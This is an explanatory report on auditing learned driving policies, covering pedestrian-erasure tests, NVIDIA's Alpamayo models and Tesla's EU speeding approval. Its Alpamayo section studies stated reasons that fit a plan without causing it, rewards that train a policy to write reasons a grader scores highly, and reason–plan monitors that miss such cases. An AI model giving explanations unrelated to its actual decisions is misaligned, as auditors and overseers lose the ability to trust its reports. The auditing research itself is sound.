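Suppose two policies meet the pedestrian in the invented scene. One plans to cover 5 metres whether or not anyone is there. The other plans 5 metres because it has detected the pedestrian, and would otherwise plan 10. Both stop before reaching the pedestrian, so a score that checks for collisions rates them equally. Erasing the pedestrian distinguishes them, because only the second policy's plan changes.

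DiffusionDrive resembles the policy that always plans short, since its plans covered half the human's distance. With its speed input at 8 metres per second, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases with the person visible and 9.2% with the person erased, so most of its safety did not depend on the person being visible. SimLingo planned more than twice the human's distance, and its plans hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases with the person visible and 36.6% with the person erased.

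Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions follow planned distance rather than perception. That is broadly right, but AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 had collision rates of 32.1% and 11.2% despite planning similar distances. Some of the gap may be because Alpamayo-1.5, which needs a longer stretch of recording, ran on fewer frames.

A policy that plans short trajectories makes less progress in every scene, including those with nobody at risk. DiffusionDrive's short plans may be a reaction to unfamiliar images rather than a cautious trade-off, since it learned from NAVSIM's recordings and the nuScenes images had to be cropped and resized to resemble them. Short plans also offer little lasting protection, because if a developer later rewards progress, as NAVSIM's score does, the plans will lengthen and may start reaching pedestrians the policy never learned to avoid. Yang and colleagues recommend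 repeating the hazard test after any such training.

The same distinction helps explain a mismatch in NAVSIM's rankings. On all 783 Singapore scenes, AutoVLA had the highest extended score, followed by Alpamayo-1.5 and DiffusionDriveV2. On the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, AutoVLA fell to fifth and DiffusionDriveV2 to last, while DiffusionDrive rose from fourth to second. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.09, so they were practically unrelated.

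Over all scenes, 95% of the spread between policies came from the score's hard conditions about the map, such as staying within the drivable area. A policy can do well on those without ever responding to a person. Near pedestrians, where the recorded car was mostly waiting, short plans scored well, and DiffusionDrive and LTF came second and third. Alpamayo-1.5 came first, though it planned slightly further than the human drove. Neither the overall ranking nor the ranking near pedestrians orders the policies by how they respond to pedestrians.

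### From Boston to Singapore

Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore. Yang and colleagues derived seven predictions from the Boston frames and fixed the pass marks before calculating anything for Singapore. The test covers five of the six policies. It excludes Alpamayo-1.5 because NVIDIA released that model after the researchers had fixed their predictions, and they measured it in both cities at once.

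| Prediction for Singapore | Held? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting moves every policy's plans further than the pedestrian does | Yes | Highest upper limit for the ratio 0.70 |
| Hazard sensitivity stays below 0.15, including its margin of error | No | Upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for the two DiffusionDrive versions |
| The order by exposure carries over | Yes | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| The order by specificity carries over, with SimLingo last | Yes | Rank correlation 0.60, exactly the pass mark |
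| Over 70% of individual values stay within their Boston margins | No | 60% |
| Policies whose two plan changes point in more different directions shift less between cities | No | Correlation −0.90, the opposite of the prediction |
| SimLingo collides most, and about as often with the pedestrian erased | Yes | Gap of 2.7 points |

Four of the seven predictions held. The policies' rankings carried over from Boston to Singapore better than the measured values did, so an auditor could use the Boston results to say which policy plans furthest in Singapore, but not by how much. With only five policies, a ranking can carry over by chance. If the Singapore ranking were random, the prediction about specificity would still have held about 9% of the time, and the one about exposure 5% of the time.

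In an analysis they had not preregistered, the researchers also compared the Boston results with how often each policy kept clear of pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes. Specificity gave the best match, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.09 for NAVSIM's leaderboard. But a count of predicted collisions with pedestrians, which needs no editing, reached 0.81. The edits therefore add little to that count for choosing among policies, though they help explain why a policy keeps clear.

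The researchers also estimated how many frames each verdict needs. They repeatedly drew $n$ frames from the 170 that all six policies shared and fitted the spread of the results with

$$\text{sd}(n) = a\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{170}}$$

where $a$ depends on the policy and the test. The spread falls to zero at 170 because the sample is then the whole pool. In a large pool, halving the gap between a policy's value and the threshold means that an auditor needs four times as many frames to tell them apart.

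For every policy, 14 frames or fewer were enough to determine the lighting result. For four policies, at most 51 frames were enough to show that their exposure differs from the human's, but AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 drive so close to the human distance that the same test would take hundreds or thousands. Showing that hazard sensitivity differs from zero would take between 57 and 1,326 frames for every policy except SimLingo, whose estimate is almost exactly zero. This test bears most directly on safety, but it usually needs the most frames because most frames don't require a reaction.

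### What a missing response can mean

These results probably reflect a fault in perception, prediction or learning rather than a low weight on pedestrians' safety. In the invented scene, suppose that waiting for the pedestrian to clear takes 10 seconds and that a collision at this speed injures the person one time in ten. A policy that detected the pedestrian, foresaw the collision and drove on would be accepting one casualty for every $10/0.1 = 100$ seconds saved. In the earlier illustration, slowing from 40 to 30 km/h added 30 million seconds of travel time per casualty avoided. Hardly any driver behaves as though an injury mattered less than two minutes' delay, so a policy could not have learned that weight by copying drivers accurately.

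SimLingo learned from computer-generated pedestrians and may not recognise real ones, so perception is a plausible explanation for its result. Evidence suggests that AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 register at least some of what is in front of them. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects that these models had mentioned in their written reasons, and the new reasons no longer mentioned them. Blanking the cameras moved AutoVLA's plans by 2.58 metres on average and Alpamayo-1.5's by 3.28 metres, so both models use their images. But the models had already noticed the erased objects, so the erasure test doesn't show whether they overlook some pedestrians.

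Prediction is harder to assess because the researchers compared each plan with the path the pedestrian actually took. In many scenes the pedestrian was crossing in front of a waiting car, but a policy given a speed of 8 metres per second might reasonably predict that the pedestrian would stay on the kerb.

The replayed speeds also conflicted with the images given to AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5. Both policies receive several images in sequence, and those images still came from a car that was mostly stationary. At the recorded speeds alone, one case in 53 (also 1.9%) was genuine avoidance, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

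Causal confusion would also produce the pattern at the higher speeds. Drivers near pedestrians have usually already slowed or stopped, so a network can match most recordings by keeping the car at its current speed. Such a policy stays stopped when its speed input is zero and keeps driving when the input indicates motion, whether or not a pedestrian is present. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which planners' standard open-loop scores changed little without any view of the road.

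A large displacement would be ambiguous too. Guo and colleagues built a simple artificial planner and deliberately made it brake for mailboxes. Removing a mailbox changed its plans more, on average, than removing a pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring the plan to gain clearance, but a plan can also gain clearance for the wrong reason.

Traces of the erased person could hide a real response. The outline grew by only 9 pixels, so a long shadow may remain on the road. Manalu and colleagues used a different eraser that also removes shadows and reflections, and their five raters scored it 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.40 and 3.65 for two alternatives. But leftover traces seem too rare to explain the main result, since the separate detector still found the pedestrian in only 8.5% of the erased frames.

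Even a clear trade-off might not come from human drivers. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation, and the published methods for AutoVLA and DiffusionDriveV2 also include reinforcement learning.

In *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead inserted pedestrians on a collision course into computer reconstructions of 88 nuScenes scenes. They tested seven planners, including LTF and DiffusionDrive. The average score, which combines collisions, road-keeping, comfort and distance completed, fell from 88.8 to 47.4 out of 100. The planners stayed on the road almost as well as before, and most of the drop came from collisions, which also cut routes short.

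This study used visible people in moving scenes, and it supports the finding that such planners handle pedestrians badly. But a planner would lose points whether it responded too weakly or not at all. The pedestrians also kept adjusting their paths to intercept the car, and the study had no human driver for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the collisions anyone could have avoided. Like the study by Yang and colleagues, it was open-loop.

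### Letting the policy drive

An open-loop test does not let the policy revise its plan. When driving, a policy that at first doesn't respond to a pedestrian 12 metres away may still brake half a second later. Whether that is soon enough depends on speed. At 4 metres per second, a car that starts braking 5 metres from the pedestrian can stop 2 metres short with firm but ordinary braking of 2.7 metres per second squared. At 8 metres per second it would need 10.7, which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. Late braking could therefore make up for some of the missing responses at 4 metres per second, but not for those nearest the pedestrian at 8.

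A closed-loop test would put the policy in a simulated street a few seconds before it reaches the pedestrian, with a speed and a series of images that agree. The auditor would run the scene with and without the pedestrian, using the same random draws, and record the smallest distance, the hardest braking and the delay. If the two runs barely differ, further pairs can narrow the explanations:

- To test perception, the auditor replaces the person with a large, plain obstacle. A policy that brakes for the obstacle but not the person probably has trouble recognising people.
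- To test prediction, the pedestrian stands still in the lane, where the policy has no crossing to foresee. If it stops for a standing person but not for one walking into its path, the fault probably lies in anticipating movement.
- To test for a misleading cue, the auditor keeps the pedestrian and removes things that usually accompany braking, such as a painted crossing or a car ahead with its brake lights on.

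A policy that passes these checks responds to people in obvious danger, so the auditor can then look for a trade-off. The pedestrian could wait at the kerb and step out in a known share of runs, while the auditor varies that share and the delay that slowing would cause. The point where the policy begins to slow gives its trade-off rate, just as the switching point in the merging test gave the angle. This test would need many runs, because the probability of the pedestrian stepping out is only meaningful if the policy encounters the same kerb often enough.

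The simulator adds further difficulties. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several policies in reconstructed nuScenes scenes. In open-loop tests, the policies' errors on reconstructed images were close to those on real ones, so the reconstruction had little effect on them. Once a policy drove, small errors accumulated and carried it into views unlike its training data. LTF averaged 46.7 out of 100, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 90.0 on the same kind of score without inserted pedestrians. The two studies used different scenes and measured distance completed differently, so the gap is only a rough guide. If a car drifts off course before it meets the pedestrian, the run can't show how the policy responds to pedestrians, which is a reason to start each run close to the pedestrian.

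The policies' rankings may also change between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites Waymo research in which the two kinds of result moved together within one family of network designs but not across families, and the six policies have several different designs. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between the two for policies that generate plans by diffusion, which DiffusionDrive and Alpamayo-1.5's path generator both use. The auditor should also not add the measurements into one score. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines whether comfort checks borrowed from other tests still measure what they were calibrated for once a policy drives in closed loop.

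No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this full series of paired tests on an imitation-trained policy, though several have run parts of it. Luo and colleagues compared scenes with and without a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, but they did so to retrain two policies and check for needless braking, not to find out why a policy failed to respond. Lin and colleagues added hostile road users to 10 closed-loop scenes but did not do matching runs without them.

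*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) has the cleanest matched design. It runs one CARLA world several times, changing only the car's path and whether an event occurs. However, the car follows a script, and the paper uses the results to evaluate video-prediction models. The closest closed-loop example with an imitation-trained policy is in *FlowSim* (2026), where TransFuser drove for 5.5 seconds in a scene altered so that the car ahead kept going instead of stopping at a red light. The simulator feeds the policy predicted internal signals instead of images, and the demonstration covers only one scene, which has no pedestrian.

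The pedestrian's behaviour would need a model too, since someone who sees a car approaching fast may step back. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) steers chosen road users in a traffic simulation with a sketched path or a written instruction while the others react. It could supply the surrounding traffic, but it produces movements, not camera images, so an auditor would have to combine it with a reconstructed street. Yang and colleagues plan to record the same scenes with and without a pedestrian from their own vehicle and re-render them. That would avoid the traces left by erasing people, but the policy would still have to drive through the scenes to show whether it brakes in time.

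## When the policy states its reasons: Alpamayo

Testing a policy by erasing pedestrians from camera frames takes many scenes, and if the policy doesn't respond, there are still several possible explanations. Some driving policies write a short reason before they plan, which seems like an easier source of evidence. But when a policy writes "yield to the pedestrian" and slows down, an auditor can't conclude that it put the pedestrian's safety ahead of progress unless the pedestrian helped cause the slowing.

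According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), researchers studying whether such reasons are faithful commonly use NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. NVIDIA presented Alpamayo-R1 in October 2025 and released Alpamayo-1.5 in March 2026. It now also offers the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, but most of the published experiments are on the first two models.

### From images to a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a policy with two parts. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a reason of a sentence or two. A smaller network then produces the path by refining random numbers, in a few steps, into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which determine the car's motion for the next 6.4 seconds. The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of them spent writing the reason.

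While refining the path, the smaller network can draw on the first model's internal record of the images, the motion and the reason. The reason can therefore influence the path, but the images and the motion can also do so independently of the reason. This design allows the policy to brake because of a pattern in the images and write a reason that has no effect on the braking.

### Reasons written after the drive

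NVIDIA taught the policy to write reasons using 700,000 video segments, each paired with a written reason. People were responsible for roughly a tenth of these labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. For a clip in which the driver reacts to something, labelling starts from a moment about half a second before the driver's behaviour changes. A human annotator then works in two stages:

1. The annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might affect the driver's decision, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or a blocked lane.
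2. The annotator watches the next six seconds, discards the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe, and picks the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering. The annotator then writes a reason that cites only things from the first stage.

This order stops a reason from citing an event that hadn't happened yet, a flaw NVIDIA found in earlier datasets. In NVIDIA's evaluation, GPT-5 scored the structured reasons 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones, and its judgments matched people's 92% of the time.

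However, the annotator knows what the driver did and infers the reason from the video, and nobody asks the driver. Someone who slowed near a crossing to look for a parking space may be labeled as yielding to a pedestrian. Haste, habit and inattention don't show on video, so the labels probably give drivers better reasons than they had. One category covers clips in which people want to cross and the driver carries on. Its definition allows two explanations: the driver had the right of way, or the pedestrians chose to let the car through. If a driver bullied them into waiting and the annotator didn't discard the clip, the label would wrongly record that they chose to wait.

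Discarding illegal and unsafe clips could also cause a mismatch between the reasons the policy states and the way it drives. The procedure for writing reasons applies this filter, but the policy learned to drive from a much larger collection. The policy may therefore have picked up habits, such as rolling through stop signs, without seeing an honest written reason for them.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) avoids writing reasons in hindsight by generating the path with a rule-based planner and converting the planner's record of constraints and scores into text. Those reasons accurately describe how the planner chose the path, but they don't explain human drivers' motives, and a policy trained on them could still give a reason that had no effect on its plan.

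### Rewarding agreement between reason and action

After imitation, NVIDIA trained the policy further by reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward:

- A separate reasoning model grades the written reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label.
- A set of rules checks whether the reason and the path agree. It converts the path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the action that the reason describes. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise.
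- A third reward penalises unsafe or jerky paths and departures from the human's path.

NVIDIA measured the effect on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters, using the most likely of six outputs for each scene:

| Training | Reason score | Agreement | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Adding the reason reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
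| Adding the reason and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Adding those two and a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The same model graded the reasons in this table and supplied the reward for them, so the rise from 3.1 to 4.5 mainly shows that the policy learned to write reasons this grader scores highly. With the reason reward alone, the reasons scored better but matched the action less often. Adding the safety reward cut close encounters by 40%, but the reason and agreement scores barely changed, so they did not reflect how much more careful the policy had become around other road users.

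Learning to write reasons seems to improve planning. NVIDIA compared a model trained with reasons to one trained on paths alone. Each model proposed six paths, and NVIDIA measured how far the best one was from the human's. In difficult scenes, the average distance was 0.87 metres with reasons and 0.99 without. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% with reasons and 17% without. Close encounters occurred in 3% and 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. These gains don't show that the sentence written in a given scene affects the plan, because training on reasons may have taught the network to represent scenes better.

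### A reason can fit the action without explaining it

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing and a parked van narrows the lane just beyond it. The policy writes "yield to the pedestrian" and plans to slow from 30 to 15 km/h. The reason sounds right, since a good driver would yield here, and a grader would rate it highly. It also matches the plan, because yielding involves slowing down.

Now the auditor erases the pedestrian, and the policy still plans to slow to 15 km/h. When the auditor restores the pedestrian and erases the van, the policy holds 30 km/h. The van caused the slowing, although the stated reason passed both checks. An auditor who trusted that reason would have concluded that the policy gives way to pedestrians, and might have expected it to do so on a street without parked vans.

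Erasing an object tests whether that object affects the plan. To test whether the sentence affects the plan, the auditor has to keep the images fixed and change the words. The two tests can give different results. The sight of a pedestrian might separately cause both the sentence and the braking, in which case editing the sentence changes nothing, even though it names the true cause. Or the sentence might control the braking, but the policy writes "yield to the pedestrian" whenever a van is in view.

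### Changing the words

Manalu and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For the words, they took the reason each policy had written, edited it, and had the policy plan again from the same images. Even a harmless rewording can move a plan a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(\text{edited}, \text{original}) - D(\text{paraphrased}, \text{original})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between two plans. The results below come from 349 recorded driving events, with three runs of each, and the effect of blanking the cameras is included for scale:

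| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Blank the cameras (no subtraction) | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

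AutoVLA's plans changed more when the reason was missing than when it was wrong, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. A fourth policy, ORION, behaved similarly on another dataset, where telling it to do something different changed its plans no more than a paraphrase did.

Alpamayo-1.5 provides the best evidence that written reasons can influence a plan. All three changes to the reason's meaning had an effect, between 14% and 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the plan 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. But deleting the reason had almost no more effect than rewording it, probably because the policy's own reason mostly repeats what the path network already gets from the images.

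These distances do not show whether the plans changed in a way that matched the new wording. A car whose cameras show a clear road shouldn't brake hard because of a false sentence, so a small response is not a driving fault. But the more a policy relies on its cameras, the less its stated reasons can explain its plans.

Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link in Alpamayo-1.5. Manalu and colleagues report that the released Alpamayo-R1 was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the agreement score of 0.85 comes from NVIDIA's small experimental version. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* attributes some improvements in Alpamayo-1.5 to reinforcement learning. But NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) also lists a newer underlying model, Cosmos-Reason2, which could account for part of the difference.

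In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that changing Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason had no effect on its plan. They tested a single scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light, and replaced its reason with five others, including an emergency stop for a red light and a left turn. This result is compatible with an average shift of half a metre over 349 events, because the plan could have stayed the same in many of those events. The plan also stayed the same when they hid the images and the car's motion, which is odd for a design that passes the reason to the path network. The new text may not have reached that network. Manalu and colleagues tested their own procedure by first feeding each policy its unedited reason.

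Other studies also find a loose connection between stated reasons and planned paths. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that changes in the two are only weakly correlated when inputs are corrupted. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a planner trained without images did about as well as one trained to reason, while removing the background information supplied as text made planning collapse. Because the two planners were trained separately, comparing them measures what learning to reason adds, but cannot show whether a policy's plan depends on the reason it states.

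### Changing the scene

When Manalu and colleagues erased the objects that the policies had cited, including 157 for Alpamayo-1.5, the new plans did not always match the new stated reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasoning was to nudge right because a truck blocked the left of the lane. With the truck erased, the reasoning changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path hardly changed. The researchers found such cases by inspection and do not report how often they occur. The finding fits Alpamayo-1.5's weak response to erased pedestrians in the earlier test.

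In AutoVLA's unedited outputs, the path ended on the side named in its stated reason in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. The same was true in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about the rate expected by chance.

This test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because many of their sideways manoeuvres are nudges, which NVIDIA defines as temporary shifts around an obstacle. A car that nudges right and returns to its lane can end up on either side of its starting line, especially if the road bends. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, so its reasons probably referred mostly to turns. NVIDIA's agreement check avoids this problem by comparing the actions along the path, but it counts any matching action as agreement, whatever caused it.

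Chembu and colleagues instead described a change to the scene in words, asking for instance how the car would have moved if the light had been red. Across 1,000 such prompts, Alpamayo-1.5 left its plan unchanged in 34% and changed it appropriately in 16.8%. WiseAD, the best of the policies with published results, changed its plan appropriately in 48.7%. Ignoring the prompt was partly reasonable, because the images still showed the original scene. The reference paths were generated by software, since nobody could record how the car would have moved in a hypothetical scene.

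Alpamayo-1.5 also answered only 36.9% of Chembu and colleagues' questions about causes correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason2, the general model it builds on, scored 70.6%. They suspect that rewarding agreement tied the policy's reasoning to typical driving. The cause of the low score remains uncertain because they compared only three policies with different rewards, retrained none of them, and counted unreadable answers as wrong.

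### Using the text in an audit

Written reasons help an auditor choose which scenes to test. An auditor with a million recorded drives can search for reasons that cite a pedestrian, then erase the pedestrian from those scenes and see whether the plan changes. Without this search, most of the tested frames would call for no reaction. A reason that correctly mentions someone at the kerb is also some evidence that the policy detected that person, so a failure of perception is less likely.

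A missing mention is much harder to interpret. NVIDIA's labelling rules keep only factors that influenced the decision, so the policy learned to leave out the rest. If it notices a pedestrian but gives that person too little weight, its stated reason probably won't mention the pedestrian. A text search would then miss the scenes where an auditor most needs to look for a bad trade-off.

Contradictions between reason and plan are easier to use. If a policy writes that it will stop but plans to accelerate, at least one of the two is wrong, and an auditor can investigate without knowing the cause. *Drive the Thoughts* collects 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 for testing monitors that look for such conflicts while the car drives. NVIDIA's small version had an agreement of 0.83, so a strict monitor would flag about one pair in six, including pairs whose reasons it could not interpret.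 It would not flag the parked van, because the reason and the plan agree.

Developers could train for a closer link between the stated reason and the plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for reasons that make the policy more confident in its own plan than it would be with no reason or with one implying another manoeuvre. This rewards the plan's dependence on the stated reason, which NVIDIA's check does not do. But it would still reward "yield to the pedestrian" in a scene where the van had prompted that sentence, so the auditor would have to erase the pedestrian and the van in turn.

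Even a reason that names the true cause of an action doesn't give the trade-off rate. A policy that will wait ten seconds for a pedestrian and one that will wait only two can both output "yield to the pedestrian" when the wait is one second. To tell them apart, an auditor has to lengthen the wait and see when each policy stops yielding.

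## Driving above the speed limit: the Dutch approval of FSD Supervised

On many roads, most traffic exceeds the speed limit, so a car that obeys it may hold up the drivers behind. European regulators had to consider this conflict when Tesla sought approval for FSD (Supervised), which it has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Much of the argument came to be about the percentage by which the car may exceed the limit.

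### What Tesla asked for

The European Union requires type approval before a manufacturer can put a driver-assistance system on the road. UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises, and Tesla concedes on its evidence page that FSD (Supervised) conflicts with them. Its first reason is that the system learns by imitating good human driving and chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with rules written for deterministic systems. Tesla also says the regulation would stop the car from taking safe actions it has learned.

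Tesla asked for five exemptions:

- On motorways, the car may begin manoeuvres itself and need not ask drivers to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor them visually.
- The same applies on other roads.
- The car may begin a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention.
- It may corner harder than the regulation permits.
- In certain cases, it may raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit it has detected.

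The fifth request covers two situations. In one, the car misreads an 80 km/h sign as 50 while the traffic does 80, so following the traffic corrects the mistake and breaks no law. In the other, the car correctly reads a limit of 50 while the traffic does 65, so following the traffic breaks the speed limit for the sake of progress and the convenience of drivers behind. In its evidence for the request, Tesla emphasises correcting wrongly detected limits, but the wording of the request allows both.

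### What the Dutch approval allows

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows exemptions for new technology that does not comply with existing rules, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026). A national authority may grant a temporary permit if the applicant shows a comparable level of safety (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*). The permit is valid only in that country unless other member states recognise it. To extend it across the EU, the authority applies to the European Commission, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.

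The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted FSD (Supervised) such an approval on 10 April 2026. Within days it notified the Commission that it would seek EU-wide approval, as Alvarez (2026) reported in *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*.

RDW's public explanations don't list the exemptions it granted. The clearest evidence about the fifth request comes from Traficom, the transport agency of Finland, which recognises the Dutch approval. Traficom describes a "contextual speed setting" as one of the system's departures from current legislation. The setting adapts the car's speed to other traffic if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. RDW therefore appears to have granted the request, at least for cases in which the detected limit may be wrong. Traficom's description doesn't cover exceeding a reliably detected limit to keep up with traffic.

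A separate function, the speed offset, let the driver exceed a known limit. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) quotes RDW's description of the offset as a driver-set percentage by which the system may depart from the limit when safety and traffic flow require it. The version approved in April allowed up to 50%. On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved a maximum of 10%. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW did not name those functions, so they may or may not include the contextual setting.

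| Speed limit | Maximum with a 50% offset | Maximum with a 10% offset | Time saved per km by driving 10% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h | 10.9 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h | 6.5 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h | 3.3 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 195 km/h | 143 km/h | 2.5 seconds |

UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* describes a further update that RDW later approved. The driver must separately confirm any maximum speed above the displayed value, and the speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red when the car exceeds it. Above 130 km/h, the driver must hold the wheel.

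These numbers set a ceiling on the learned policy. They don't show what speed it chooses below that ceiling.

### Speeding cars compared with the traffic around them

Tesla's evidence for the fifth request is its Study 8, which used 708 randomly selected samples of driving by its European engineering fleet. In every sample, the car was exceeding the speed limit it had detected, and a function called "vision max speed" had raised its maximum speed above that limit. At least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction, ahead or behind. Tesla left out 28 samples in which the car or the surrounding traffic was moving below 25 km/h.

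In 668 of the remaining 680 samples (98%), the car drove at or below the median speed of the surrounding vehicles. In the other 12, it slightly exceeded the median but never the speed of the fastest vehicle. Another part of the evidence page gives 99.9% rather than 100% for the comparison with the fastest vehicle. Both figures could be correct if the car was the fastest in one of the 28 slow samples.

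If the samples were independent, the share above the median would lie between about 0.9% and 3.1%. Because every sample starts with a speeding car, the study can't show how often the car speeds. One policy might exceed the limit by 3 km/h on 1% of its distance, and another by 20 km/h on 60%. If both kept pace with the traffic whenever they were speeding, both could get the same 98%.

Tesla compares the car's speed with that of other vehicles but doesn't report how far the car exceeded the limit. It also doesn't report the true limit, so some of the 680 samples may show a car driving legally after misreading a sign. The samples exclude empty roads by design, although speeding is hardest to justify there because the car has no traffic to keep up with.

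The comparison is also easy to pass. In a single lane, a car cannot drive faster than the one ahead for long. If only one other vehicle is present, its speed is the median. If a Tesla leads at 65 km/h where the limit is 50 and the driver behind keeps up, the sample would count as matching the traffic, even though the Tesla set the pace.

Tesla has a reason for using other drivers as the standard, since a car that drives at 50 on an 80 km/h road because it has the wrong limit could become an obstacle. Large differences in speed also lead to more braking and overtaking. Germany's transport ministry went further, saying that "minor speeding can contribute to a more even and fluid traffic", depending on the situation, according to TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading 'Full Self Driving' name*.

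But the median measures what drivers do, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish from what road users think drivers ought to do. A policy trained to imitate people will tend to match their speeds, so comparing its speeds with theirs mostly tests whether the imitation worked. Matching the traffic also perpetuates speeding. If people drive at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and 30% of the cars are automated, the average speed is 57 km/h when the automated cars obey the limit and 60 km/h when they match everyone else.

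Pedestrians do not contribute to the median either. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 30 km/h in 13.3 metres. If a child steps out at that distance, the same car hits the child at about 18 km/h if it was travelling at 33 km/h, and at about 43 km/h if it was travelling at 45 km/h.

According to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, a Brussels pedestrians' association found that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that the Belgian advocacy group Johanna.be recorded speeds up to 50% above the limit, which matches the old maximum offset. The 55% can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use without knowing how many stretches were tested and what offset the driver had chosen,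 but it suggests that speeding in 30 km/h zones was not confined to rare misread signs.

### A test of what makes the car speed

A regulator with a test track could find out why the car exceeds a limit. The track would have signs showing a known limit, and hired drivers would travel in the next lane, where they neither block the car nor push it from behind. The regulator would change one condition at a time:

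- **Traffic:** there is no traffic, then a group of cars at the limit, then the same group at 10%, 20% and 40% above it.
- **Sign:** the speed-limit sign is clearly visible, then covered.
- **Driver's setting:** the offset is 0%, then 10%.
- **Risk:** the kerb is empty, then a dummy of a child stands beside it.

Let $L$ be the true limit, $u$ the median speed of the other cars and $v$ the speed of the tested car. The results with traffic can be summarised as

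$$v - L = a + b\,(u - L)$$

Here $a$ is how far the car exceeds the limit when the traffic obeys it, and $b$ is the share of the traffic's excess that the car copies. If $a$ is zero and the car drives at 62 km/h in a 50 km/h zone where the traffic drives at 65 km/h, then $b = 12/15 = 0.8$. The runs without traffic show separately whether the car speeds when alone.

Covering the sign separates the two situations in Tesla's request. If the contextual setting only compensates for an unclear limit, $b$ should be close to zero when the sign is visible and much higher when it is covered. If $b$ is high in both cases, the car follows speeding traffic whether or not the limit is clear. The regulator could also run three cars at 50 km/h and two at 65 to see whether the tested car follows the majority or the faster cars.

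The runs with the child dummy measure how the car trades travel time against safety. A car that slows from 60 to 50 km/h beside the dummy takes 12 seconds longer per kilometre in exchange for a lower risk. A car that stays at 60 may not have detected the dummy, so the regulator would also need runs with the dummy in the road to check whether the car detects it.

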